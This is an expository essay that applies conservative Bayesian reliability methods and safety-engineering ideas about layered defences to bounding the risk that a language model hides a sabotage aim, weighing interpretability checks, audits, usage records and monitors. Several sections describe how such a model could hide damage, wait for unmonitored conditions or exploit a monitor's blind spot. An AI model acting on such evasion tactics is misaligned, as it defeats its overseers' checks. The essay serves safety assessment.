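If an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.0005, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.010495, of which 0.01 comes from the 1% doubt. To use a failure probability of one in 1,000 based on a claim that the pfd is below one in 10,000, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in that claim.

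This answers the question about Sizewell B, at least for a system with no operating record. Bishop and colleagues give the example of someone who is 99% confident that the pfd is below one in 100,000 and therefore treats it as certain that the pfd is below one in 1,000. By their formula the bound is about one in 100, which is ten times too high to support that conclusion.

After only 50 uses without failure, the bound falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573, because a system that fails often is unlikely to complete 50 uses without failing. But the bound can never fall below 0.0005, however long the record becomes. The assessor has given no reason to think that the pfd is any better than *y*, so the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at *y*.

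### Adding a probability of perfection

Bishop and colleagues remove that floor by letting the assessor assign a probability *θ* to a pfd of exactly zero. In the worked example, a model without the aim cannot sabotage because of it, so *θ* is the probability that the model lacks the aim, which is 90% before the developer runs any checks. The assessor does not estimate how often a model with the aim would act on it.

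The bound follows in four steps:

1. Put probability *θ* on a pfd of zero and the remaining 1 − *θ* on a single unknown value, *z*.
2. A perfect model is certain to survive *n* uses, and an imperfect one survives with probability (1 − *z*)ⁿ.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a surviving model is imperfect is (1 − *θ*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ].
4. Multiply this by *z* to get the expected pfd, and choose the *z* that makes the product largest.

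With *θ* at 90% and 10,000 uses, the worst *z* is about 1.04 in 10,000. A defective model with that rate would have a 35% chance of completing all 10,000 uses without sabotage. The probability that the model is defective falls to 3.8%, and multiplying this by *z* gives 3.9 in a million.

When *θ* is high, a simple approximation shows what drives the result:

worst-case expected pfd ≈ 0.37 × (1 − *θ*)/*θ* ÷ *n*

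The 0.37 is 1/*e*, the approximate chance that a system with a pfd of 1/*n* completes *n* uses without failure. The fraction (1 − *θ*)/*θ* is the odds of imperfection. A clean result from a check without false alarms multiplies those odds by the check's miss rate, so it multiplies the bound by nearly the same factor.

| Clean results counted | *θ* | Odds of imperfection | Worst-case expected pfd after 10,000 uses | Uses needed for the same bound with no checks |
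|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.111 | 3.9 per million | 10,000 |
| Interpretability check | 93.4% | 0.071 | 2.6 per million | 15,400 |
| Check and audit, independent misses | 97.9% | 0.021 | 0.8 per million | 50,500 |
| Check and audit, where the audit catches everything the check does | 96.8% | 0.033 | 1.2 per million | 32,400 |

The last column puts interpretability evidence and operating experience on the same scale. The clean interpretability result is equivalent to about 5,400 more failure-free uses, which a busy AI service might handle quickly. If every assumption behind the formula held, a developer could get more reassurance by waiting than by running the check. The check matters most before release, when there is no record of use and the worst case is a defective model that sabotages every time. The bound then equals the doubt about the aim, which the clean result lowers from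 10% to 6.6%.

### Claims about longer periods

A developer usually wants to know about more than the next use. It would be natural to take the 3.9 in a million and calculate the chance of no sabotage in *m* further uses as (1 − 0.0000039)ᵐ. Bishop and colleagues warn against doing this with a conservative bound, because the worst prior for one measure of reliability is generally not the worst for another. CBI has to search again for the prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving all *m* uses. After the first 10,000 clean uses, the results are:

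| Further uses | No checks counted | Clean interpretability check | Both clean, independent misses | Shortcut from 3.9 per million, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| 100,000 | 92.7% | 95.2% | 98.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.5% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Here the shortcut is safe but far too pessimistic. It treats every model as sabotaging 3.9 times in a million uses, although the assessor thinks at least 90% of such models would never sabotage. The correct figure can never fall below *θ*, which Zhao and colleagues give as a reason to assess perfection. To be 99% confident of no failures in 100 uses, an assessor needs a pfd of about one in 10,000, and for 10,000 uses, about one in a million. An assessor who is 99% confident in perfection has the same confidence of no failures over any number of uses.

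Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how regulators can certify airliners that nobody could test for long enough. Without other information, *n* hours free of failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n*. With 95% prior confidence that the software has no critical faults, the chance of a further 10*n* hours without a critical failure is about 96% under the worst-case formula. A new type of aircraft therefore needs only enough assurance at first to cover the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than its whole working life, and their operating record then supports the next stage. An AI developer could release a model in stages on the same principle, but only if the model and the way people use it stay much the same between stages.

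### What perfection can mean for a language model

Every language model makes mistakes, so nobody could give a useful probability that one will never produce a harmful output, and the claim has to concern a single defect. In the worked example, the pfd counts only acts of sabotage that come from the hidden aim, so a model without the aim has a pfd of zero by definition. Zhao and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, which is slightly broader because it includes a model that has the aim but never has occasion to act on it in that environment. The probability that the model lacks the aim is therefore a lower bound on *θ*.

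This narrow definition makes the classification of incidents very important. If a model deletes a customer's files, someone has to decide whether this was an error or sabotage, because only sabotage counts against the claim, and one confirmed act defeats it. Salako and Muhammad show that if *θ* is the assessor's only stated belief, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of surviving any future uses to zero. The failure proves that the system is not perfect, and the assessor has stated no other belief that rules out a pfd close to 1. Developers would have a strong incentive to call ambiguous incidents errors, so the rules for classifying them should be fixed before release.

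It is also unclear what would justify a high *θ* for a language model. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert reasoning that a system is simple, that its designers kept the design simple and partly verified it, and that they may have got it completely right. They think experts would find this easier to defend than a claim that a complex system will eventually fail, but extremely rarely. A language model has none of that simplicity. Interpretability can still support a claim about one disposition, but the starting figure of 90% in the worked example is invented. An assessor who started at 50% would get a bound of 28 in a million after 10,000 clean uses, or 19 in a million with the clean interpretability result as well.

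### Allowing for a small failure rate

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replace the belief that a system is perfect with confidence *θ* that its failure rate is at most a small number *ε*. They apply this weaker belief to autonomous vehicles, which could suffer a fatal tyre failure even if their software were perfect. They also argue that no amount of historical evidence could distinguish a system without design faults from one whose faults cause failures only very rarely.

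In their example, human drivers have 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and a company aims to build a car that is 100 times safer. The company wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A classical statistical test, which uses no prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the company is 90% confident before testing that the car is 100 times safer, CBI requires only 69 million. If it is only 10% confident, CBI requires 476 million. CBI can therefore require less testing than the classical test if the assessor has a strong prior belief and can justify it.

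For autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues expect this justification to come mostly from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods, but they cannot yet prove that the machine-learning parts are designed correctly. This limits what an AI developer can borrow from the example, because the sabotage claim is about the machine-learning part.

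In the worked example, suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the chance of sabotage on each use is at most one in a million, but won't claim that it is zero. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability at one in a million. This adds *ε*, here one in a million, to the earlier bound, so 3.9 in a million becomes 4.9, and the 0.8 that counts both clean results becomes 1.8. The addition matters more as the record gets longer. After a million clean uses, the bound is 1.04 in a million, compared with 0.04 for an assessor who is 90% confident that the chance is zero.

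The weaker belief is easier to accept because it allows for rare sabotage unrelated to a stable aim, for example when an unusual prompt leads the model to play a saboteur. But it also requires a number for how often a model without the aim would sabotage anything, which interpretability does not supply. A clean check is evidence about whether the aim is present, but it provides little evidence about that rate.

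### Partial verification of neural networks

Zhao and colleagues mention that researchers have used CBI in assurance cases for deep learning. They also suggest that formal verification of neural networks could help justify the prior belief. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. Like an interpretability check, such a proof is usually incomplete, but it affects the calculation differently.

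If a proof rules out failure for 99.9% of the uses the system will meet, the pfd can be at most one in 1,000. In the worked example this would not change the bound, because the worst case after 10,000 clean uses is already a model that sabotages about once in 10,000. If the proof covered 99.999% of uses, the worst *z* would be one in 100,000 and the bound would fall from 3.9 to 0.9 in a million. Such a partial proof helps only when the unproved share of uses is smaller than about 1/*n*, whereas a partial interpretability check gives some credit at any coverage, because it lowers the probability that the defect exists. But the credit from a proof is much firmer, provided that the developer can define sabotage precisely enough for a verifier to check and knows how often the unproved inputs occur. Both conditions look very hard to meet for a general-purpose language model.

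### How cautious assumptions can give optimistic answers

Zhao and colleagues also show that a prior chosen to be conservative about one quantity can be too optimistic about another. They took the prior that gives the worst expected failure rate and used it to calculate confidence in a bound on that rate. They also took the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the bound and used it to calculate the expected failure rate. Both results were more favourable than the true worst case for the quantity being calculated.

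The same mistake is possible in the worked example. A developer would be wrong to report that 10,000 uses without incident had removed more than half of the doubt about the aim, even though the probability that the model is defective fell from 10% to 3.8% in the calculation of the 3.9 in a million. The 3.8% depends on a defective model acting about once in 10,000 uses, the rate CBI uses because it maximises the expected pfd. The rate that maximises the doubt about the aim is close to zero. At that rate, a defective model would almost certainly get through 10,000 uses without incident, and the doubt would stay at 10%.

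In their earlier work on perfection, Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of worst case was too conservative to be of much practical interest. They propose that the assessor rule out any priors that fit the original statements but seem unreasonable. The assessor has to do this before seeing the test evidence, to avoid changing beliefs to suit the results. For the sabotage claim, an assessor might argue that at least half of defective models would act at least once per 1,000 uses. The clean record almost eliminates those models, and the worst-case doubt falls to 5.3%.

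An assessor who cannot defend such a statement can still use the record, but only to put an upper bound on how often sabotage happens. Only the interpretability check and the behavioural audit can then reduce the doubt about the aim itself.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

These results assume that the developer recognises every failure. That is a reasonable approximation for a reactor protection system that either shuts the reactor down or does not. It is much less reasonable for sabotage, because a model with a concealed aim has a reason to hide the damage or make it look accidental.

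If monitoring detects each act of sabotage with an independent probability *s*, the probability that a model with pfd *z* has no known incident in *n* uses is (1 − *sz*)ⁿ. The worst-case bound then becomes 1/*s* times as large, so 3.9 in a million becomes 7.9 in a million if monitoring detects half of all sabotage, and 39 in a million if it detects a tenth. The monitoring's detection rate therefore needs its own evidence, just as the interpretability check's does. That rate may also differ between kinds of sabotage, and a model could use information about how the monitoring works to commit the kind that goes undetected.

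### Defects that wait

A record of use is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. Bishop and colleagues require the test uses to be statistically representative of real operation, so that each kind of use is as likely in the record as it will be later. A model that acts on its aim only when the right opportunity arises breaks this condition.

Suppose a fifth of defective models would wait for conditions that never occur during the limited release. Out of 100 models, 90 are sound, 8 have an aim that could become apparent during the release, and 2 have an aim that could not. A clean record of any length cannot rule out those last 2. If it rules out all of the other 8, the chance that a remaining model is waiting is 2/92, or 2.2%. Once the right conditions occur, the chance of sabotage could also be as high as 2.2%, which is more than 5,000 times the calculated bound of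 3.9 in a million.

If an interpretability check detects waiting aims as well as it detects others, a clean result lowers the 2.2% to 1.4%, which no number of further uses under the same conditions would do. But the check may well be worse at finding waiting aims, because such an aim may leave little trace in the model's activations until the model meets the conditions that trigger it.

Software engineers have made costly mistakes about changes in operating conditions even when the software had no hidden aim. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) recall that the designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4. The reuse depended on the false belief that the new rocket's conditions would be no more demanding.

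### Doubt about independence

The formula (1 − *z*)ⁿ also assumes that each use is an independent trial. Uses of an AI model often come in groups that share a customer or a type of task. If a model's aim concerns one customer, it might sabotage all of that customer's work and no one else's. If 10,000 uses come from 100 equally active customers and, in the extreme case, every use by the same customer has the same outcome, the record contains only 100 independent trials, and the bound in the worked example rises from 3.9 to about 390 in a million.

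*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to be unsure whether the trials are independent. Its model has two unknowns, the pfd and *λ*, the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. If *λ* equals the pfd, the trials are independent. If *λ* is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. If *λ* is 1, every trial has the same outcome, so a system with a pfd of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing all its tests, however many it is given.

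Salako and Zhao tried this with three different priors, which gave between 60% and 83% confidence that the pfd was below one in 10,000. In each case they allowed a 5% probability that outcomes were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, whereas it rose towards certainty when they assumed independence. Doubt about negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, made no visible difference.

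Good results could eventually reduce confidence because each of Salako and Zhao's priors gives no probability to a pfd of exactly zero. If trials were independent, any system with some chance of failing would eventually fail, so a very long clean record becomes easier to explain by clustered successes than by a low pfd. Salako and Zhao report preliminary evidence that including a probability of perfection greatly reduces this effect, which makes sense because a perfect system passes every test whether or not the outcomes are correlated. In the worked example, a clean record cannot lower the probability that the model is sound below the original 90%, however the uses depend on each other.

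The fall in confidence is also less alarming than it looks. When *λ* is 1, a system that has succeeded so far will keep succeeding, so a high pfd no longer means a high chance of failure on the next use. Salako and Zhao suggest examining whether other reliability measures are more or less sensitive to doubts about independence. For a model with a hidden aim, though, a run of successes offers only limited reassurance, because a change of customer or task can end it.

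### When the developer updates the model

AI developers often replace a model with a newer version, and under a strict reading of the rules the record of use would then restart from zero. The developer will usually believe the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much support this belief provides when the assessor holds it with confidence *c*.

If the assessor knows the old system's pfd exactly and has no record for the new one, the chance that the new system fails on its next use could be as high as 1 − *c*(1 − old pfd). With *c* at 90% and an old pfd of one in 1,000, that is about 10%. The figure is this high because the belief does not limit how bad the new system might be if it is worse.

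A probability of perfection carries over better, but not completely. If the assessor has confidence *θ* that the old system was perfect, the new system is perfect with probability at least *θ* + *c* − 1. This bound assumes the worst case, in which the assessor's doubts about the old system and about the comparison never overlap. In the worked example, two clean results with independent misses raised *θ* to 97.9%. If the developer then updates the model and is 95% confident that the new version is no worse, the guaranteed probability of perfection falls to 92.9%. Even after 10,000 clean uses of the new version, the bound on the probability of failure is 2.7 in a million instead of 0.8, so the update more than cancels the benefit of the interpretability check. With 99% confidence in the comparison, the bound would be 1.2 in a million.

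Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one example, the old system had an expected pfd of about one in 1,000. After 10,000 failure-free uses of the new system, this prior gives an expected pfd of 83 in a million, while the true worst case is 138 in a million.

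This happens because an improvement can make a bad system harder to catch. If the old system was so unreliable that it would have failed early in testing, the new one might be just good enough to pass and still fail later. Using the old distribution unchanged leaves out that possibility.

Zhao and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where the old version also has a long clean record. An autonomous car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company then releases a new version:

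| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the original version needed from the start. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had 90% confidence that the original version met its safety goal, but for the new version has only an 80% belief about how it compares with the original. Driving more miles with the old version can eventually make the result for the new version worse. If the old version's record becomes extremely good, the worst-case explanation is that it was exceptionally safe and the new one is not as good.

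This gives an AI developer a strong reason to rerun the interpretability check after an update. A clean result on the updated version is direct evidence about a model that nobody has yet examined, which a repeat run on the same model would not provide. The developer still has to show that the check works as well on the new version as on the old one, because training can change how a model represents an aim and cause an old probe to measure the wrong signal.

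## Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards

The most favourable results so far come from multiplying the miss rates of the interpretability check and the behavioural audit (0.64 × 0.30 = 19.2%), which assumes that the two miss defects independently. With more safeguards, the same rule can give a very small combined failure rate even when each safeguard fails fairly often. For example, four safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in 10,000. Safety engineers have argued for decades about when this multiplication is valid.

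### The Swiss cheese model

People often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, an image the psychologist James Reason made famous. In Reason's *Human error* (2000), each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, and the holes are its weaknesses. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

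The slices in Reason's model came from nuclear engineering. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a pub napkin in 1987, and Reason added the holes. The planes represented defence in depth, the principle of placing several barriers between a reactor and a disaster. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested comparing the planes to slices of cheese.

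Turning this picture into a calculation takes two further assumptions. Holes must open at random, and a hole in one slice must not make a hole in the next more likely. The chance that every layer fails is then the product of the separate failure rates:

P(all fail) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the model in nearly these terms, with holes that open and close at random and align by chance. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute calculates that three independent safeguards would allow one disaster in more than 12,000 cases. It contrasts this with a calculation that allows for dependence, since a sailor on watch is more likely to fail to contain a fire on a ship already in poor condition.

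Reason's own model does not justify multiplying the failure rates. A central part of the model is the *latent condition*, a weakness that can exist for years before an accident and often results from a management decision about training, staffing or maintenance. One such decision can weaken several defences at once. After studying accidents such as the loss of Challenger, Reason added a path to his diagram that runs directly from management decisions to the defences.

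Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objected in 2011 that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the model against her wider criticisms. He agrees that the chance of every barrier failing is exceedingly small only if the barriers are independent, and adds that often they are not, but he does not blame the model for this. He thinks major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were missing, usually for organisational reasons. Reason, who created the model, wrote that standard scientific methods could not refute it and that he had never intended it to be scientific at that level. This is a fair defence of the model as a teaching aid, but it does not support using the model to calculate a number.

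Safeguards can easily depend on each other. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, lists three safeguards against operating on the wrong part of the body. Staff follow conventions for labelling left and right on scans, the surgeon marks the site with the patient beforehand, and someone checks the record and the mark in the operating room. If the record is wrong from the start, the surgeon may mark the wrong side, and the final check will miss the error because the record and the mark agree.

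### Layers that pass an independence test

Refineries and chemical plants multiply failure rates routinely, but they restrict which safeguards may enter the calculation. In *layer of protection analysis*, an analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the pfd of each protective layer:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × pfd₁ × pfd₂ × …

A layer counts only if it can prevent the accident by itself. It must also work regardless of what started the trouble and whether any other counted layer has failed, and someone must be able to test it and audit the results.

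Suppose a chemical reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. An operator who hears the temperature alarm fails to respond in time one time in 10, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. If all three safeguards are independent, multiplying these rates gives one burst in a million years. If the alarm and the shutdown read the same thermometer, they are not independent, so the analyst counts only the shutdown of the two, and the estimate becomes one burst in 100,000 years.

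The same test could change the result of the worked example. If one team used the same list of known deceptive behaviours to train the probe and design the behavioural audit, that list is a shared part, like the thermometer. An analyst would then count only the audit, the better of the two, and the doubt would stay at 3.2% instead of falling to 2.1%.

This test is good at detecting dependence caused by shared equipment and staff. It is less good at detecting dependence between safeguards that share nothing, yet are both more likely to fail on the same cases.

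### Why difficult cases raise the joint failure rate

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of this second kind of dependence in 1985. They considered all the programs that separate teams might write for the same task. They defined *θ*(*x*) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on input *x*, which measures how difficult the input is. The probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of *θ*.

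Now choose two programs from teams that never communicated. On one particular input their failures really are independent, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

joint failure rate = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two programs fail together at a higher rate than the product, even though neither team copied from the other.

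For example, suppose that two layers each miss 10% of cases in the easy half of the population and 90% in the difficult half. Each layer misses 50% overall, so the product is 25%. The true joint rate is the average of 0.1² and 0.9², which is 41%. The 16-point difference is the variance of the miss rate across the two halves. A case that the first layer misses has a 90% chance of being from the difficult half, so the second layer will miss it 82% of the time, not 50%.

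Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. There are now two difficulty functions, *θ*_A and *θ*_B, and the correction is their covariance:

joint failure rate = (average of *θ*_A) × (average of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the half that is difficult for the first layer is easy for the second, and vice versa, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, well below the product of 25%. This is the best theoretical reason to combine an interpretability check with a behavioural audit, since a defect that leaves no trace in behaviour might still leave one in the activations. Only measurement can show whether the defects that are difficult for one are easy for the other.

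Both models describe an average over all the programs that the teams might have written. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a particular system can differ greatly from the average, so a developer cannot apply a correction from the theory to one pair of safeguards.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Leveson had tested the independence assumption long before she criticized Reason. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write 27 programs to one specification. It described a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch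 an interceptor.

Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 inputs with multiple failures, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their chosen level of 99%.

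The results for individual pairs can be more extreme. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures, but there were 325.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one programmer also forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

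Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had already answered several possible objections:

- **The programmers were students.** Many had worked as professionals, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others shared.
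- **They had similar backgrounds.** The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.
- **The tests were unrealistic.** Each test represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that a real project would probably duplicate only its most critical functions, which may be small. They accept that the result applies to one problem and might not extend to others. But it is a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the idea that separate development guarantees independent failures.

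A second dispute concerns what follows from the result. Rejecting independence does not show that a second program is useless, and Knight and Leveson say so. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Averaged over all possible pairs, both programs failed on about 13 inputs in a million. Independence predicts about 0.4, so multiplying would have been wrong by a factor of more than 30. But a single program failed on about 700 in a million on average, so a system that is safe whenever either program is right would have failed about 54 times less often. (One poor program accounts for half of all the failures, so the average does not describe a typical program.)

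### Why testing rarely rescues the product

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing safeguards together cannot justify multiplying their failure rates at the very low rates life-critical systems need. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint rate is no higher takes about three million demands without a joint failure. A developer who ran that test would have measured the whole system directly and would no longer need to multiply.

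Smaller tests can still provide some information, but it is easy to misread. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) consider an assessor who knows that one channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000. The rate at which both fail together must lie between zero and one in 2,000, and the assessor treats every value in that range as equally likely. The pair then handles 10,000 demands without either channel failing, yet the assessor's median estimate of the joint failure rate rises from 250 to 420 in a million.

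This happens because the assessor treats the separate failure rates as certain. At those rates, at least one channel should fail on about 15 of the 10,000 demands if the two never fail together, but on only about 10 if the second fails only when the first does. A record with no failures is unlikely either way, but it is more likely if the failures overlap. In practice, an assessor who sees such a record should probably start to doubt the separate rates instead.

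In another case, the first channel fails ten times and the second five times, but never together. Independent channels would be expected to fail together only 0.005 times, so the lack of joint failures is almost no evidence that these channels do better than independent ones. Littlewood and colleagues take it as a sign that the channels complement each other, because they mistakenly expect 2.5 joint failures under independence. The 2.5 comes from the assessor's prior, under which half of the second channel's failures are shared on average. The record is evidence against that much overlap.

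### Adding a term for common causes

Engineers who cannot rule out shared causes often add an explicit allowance for them. The *beta factor*, *β*, is the proportion of one component's failures that come from a cause that disables its duplicates too, such as a flood, a bad batch of parts or the same mistake in maintenance. For two identical components that each fail with probability *p*:

joint failure rate ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

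The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers the remaining failures, which the method treats as independent. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100 demands and *β* is 5%. The joint rate is about 5.9 in 10,000, nearly six times the simple product. A third sensor reduces it only to 5.0 in 10,000, although the simple product would fall to one in a million. Adding more sensors cannot bring the rate below *βp*, because the shared cause disables them all.

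For industrial equipment, engineers estimate *β* from failure records and from checklists about how well a design separates the components. Values between about 1% and 10% are common. Nobody has comparable records for probes and behavioural audits, so an AI developer who chose 5% would be using a value based on hardware such as valves and sensors.

The formula also needs adjusting for the worked example, where the two miss rates differ. If a tenth of the audit's misses come from a cause that also defeats the interpretability check, and the rest are independent, 20.0% of defective models get past both safeguards, compared with 19.2% under full independence. If half of the audit's misses have a shared cause, 23.6% get past both.

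These corrections are small because the interpretability check is weak. It misses 64% of defects, so complete overlap could raise the joint rate to at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times the product. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, complete overlap would raise the joint rate to 1,000 times the product. A developer who improves the check will therefore need stronger evidence of independence to claim the full benefit.

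### When one safeguard may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby can justify multiplying probabilities in one arrangement, a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe, as in the reactor protection at Sizewell B. The assessor estimates the probability of failure on demand for the complex channel, A, and the probability of imperfection for the simple channel, B.

The derivation is short:

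1. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, because a perfect B never fails.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does.
3. The chance of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. If both probabilities are known, these two events are independent, so the bound is their product.

The fourth step works because imperfection is a permanent property of channel B, while A's failure depends on which demand arrives. Learning that B has a fault somewhere is not evidence that this demand is difficult for A. The step does not work with two ordinary channels, because B's failure on the same demand would be evidence that the demand is difficult.

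The multiplication therefore uses a failure rate and a probability of imperfection, not two failure rates. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

In practice the assessor knows neither number exactly, and uncertainty about one may be linked to uncertainty about the other. Suppose the designers understood the requirements either well or badly, with equal probability. If they understood them well, A's pfd is 0.0001 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If they understood them badly, the numbers are 0.0019 and 19%. Multiplying the averages, 0.001 and 10%, gives 100 in a million. The correct bound is the average of the products from the two cases, which is 181 in a million.

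Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such a link is a fault that could affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They give this a probability *C* and assume that the system certainly fails if it is present. The bound becomes approximately:

*C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They think an assessor could plausibly put *C* as low as one in ten million, but suggest one in 100,000 so that it also covers any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs. British nuclear guidance sets the same limit on claims about common-cause faults. Setting *C* to one in 100,000 doubles the total in the example above to two in 100,000. The method is convenient, but the assessor must still judge whether *C* covers all the dependence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand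 (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still be dependent there.

The argument can also apply to a released AI model. The model can serve as channel B, because it never commits this kind of sabotage if it lacks the aim. Channel A could be a monitor that examines every use and blocks any sabotage it detects. If the probability that the model has the aim is 2.1% after both clean results, and sabotage could get past a hypothetical monitor on one use in 100, then the chance of successful sabotage on the next use is at most 0.021 × 0.01, or about two in 10,000.

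The one in 100 must be the proportion of uses on which at least one form of sabotage available to the model would get past the monitor. It cannot be the monitor's average miss rate on a set of test examples, because the derivation allows a defective model to act whenever the monitor would fail. A monitor could catch 99% of test examples and still have a blind spot that a model could exploit on every task. In that case the monitor would not lower the bound, which would remain 2.1%.

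### Bounds for the worked example

An assessor who knows only the two separate miss rates can still limit the joint rate. Out of 100 defective models, the interpretability check misses 64 and the audit misses 30. Both cannot miss more than 30, because the audit misses only 30. They could also both miss none, if the 36 models that the check catches include all 30 that the audit misses. In general, for miss rates *a* and *b*, the Fréchet bounds are:

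max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

An assessor can narrow the range of 0% to 30% by defending a further belief, for example about where the audit fails. Suppose the audit misses 30% of defects both inside and outside the interpretability check's coverage. The check misses all 60 defects outside its coverage and the audit misses 18 of them, so both miss 18. Of the 40 defects inside, the check misses only 4, so both miss between 0 and 4. The joint rate is therefore between 18% and 22%, and the calculation does not assume that the check and the audit fail independently within the covered part.

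An assessor may also have a degree of confidence in independence itself. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* derives bounds from the assessor's probability that the dependence between two channels is "not worse than independence". In the simple case where the separate miss rates are known, an assessor with 80% confidence in this can weight the product by 80% and the upper Fréchet bound by 20%, which gives 0.8 × 19.2% + 0.2 × 30% = 21.4%.

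| Belief about overlap | Both miss | Doubt after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| The check catches everything that the audit misses | 0% | 0% |
| The audit is equally good inside and outside the check's coverage | 18–22% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Misses are independent | 19.2% | 2.1% |
| A tenth of the audit's misses share a cause with the check's | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| 80% confidence that overlap is no worse than independence | at most 21.4% | at most 2.3% |
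| The audit catches everything that the check catches | 30% | 3.2% |

The audit alone leaves a doubt of 3.2%, so the interpretability check gets no credit in the last row. A cautious assessor who knows nothing about the overlap has to use that row. The belief in the second row is enough to bring the doubt below 2.5%, but it is the easiest to challenge, because a defect that leaves no readable trace in the activations might also be unusually hard for an audit to find.

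### An audit that happened once

James Reason wrote that the holes in real defences continually open, shut and move. That is a reasonable description of a tired nurse or a faulty valve, which may fail once and work the next time, but not of an audit that finished before release. If the audit missed the model's aim, that aim is still present in every later use, and the completed audit can't detect it then.

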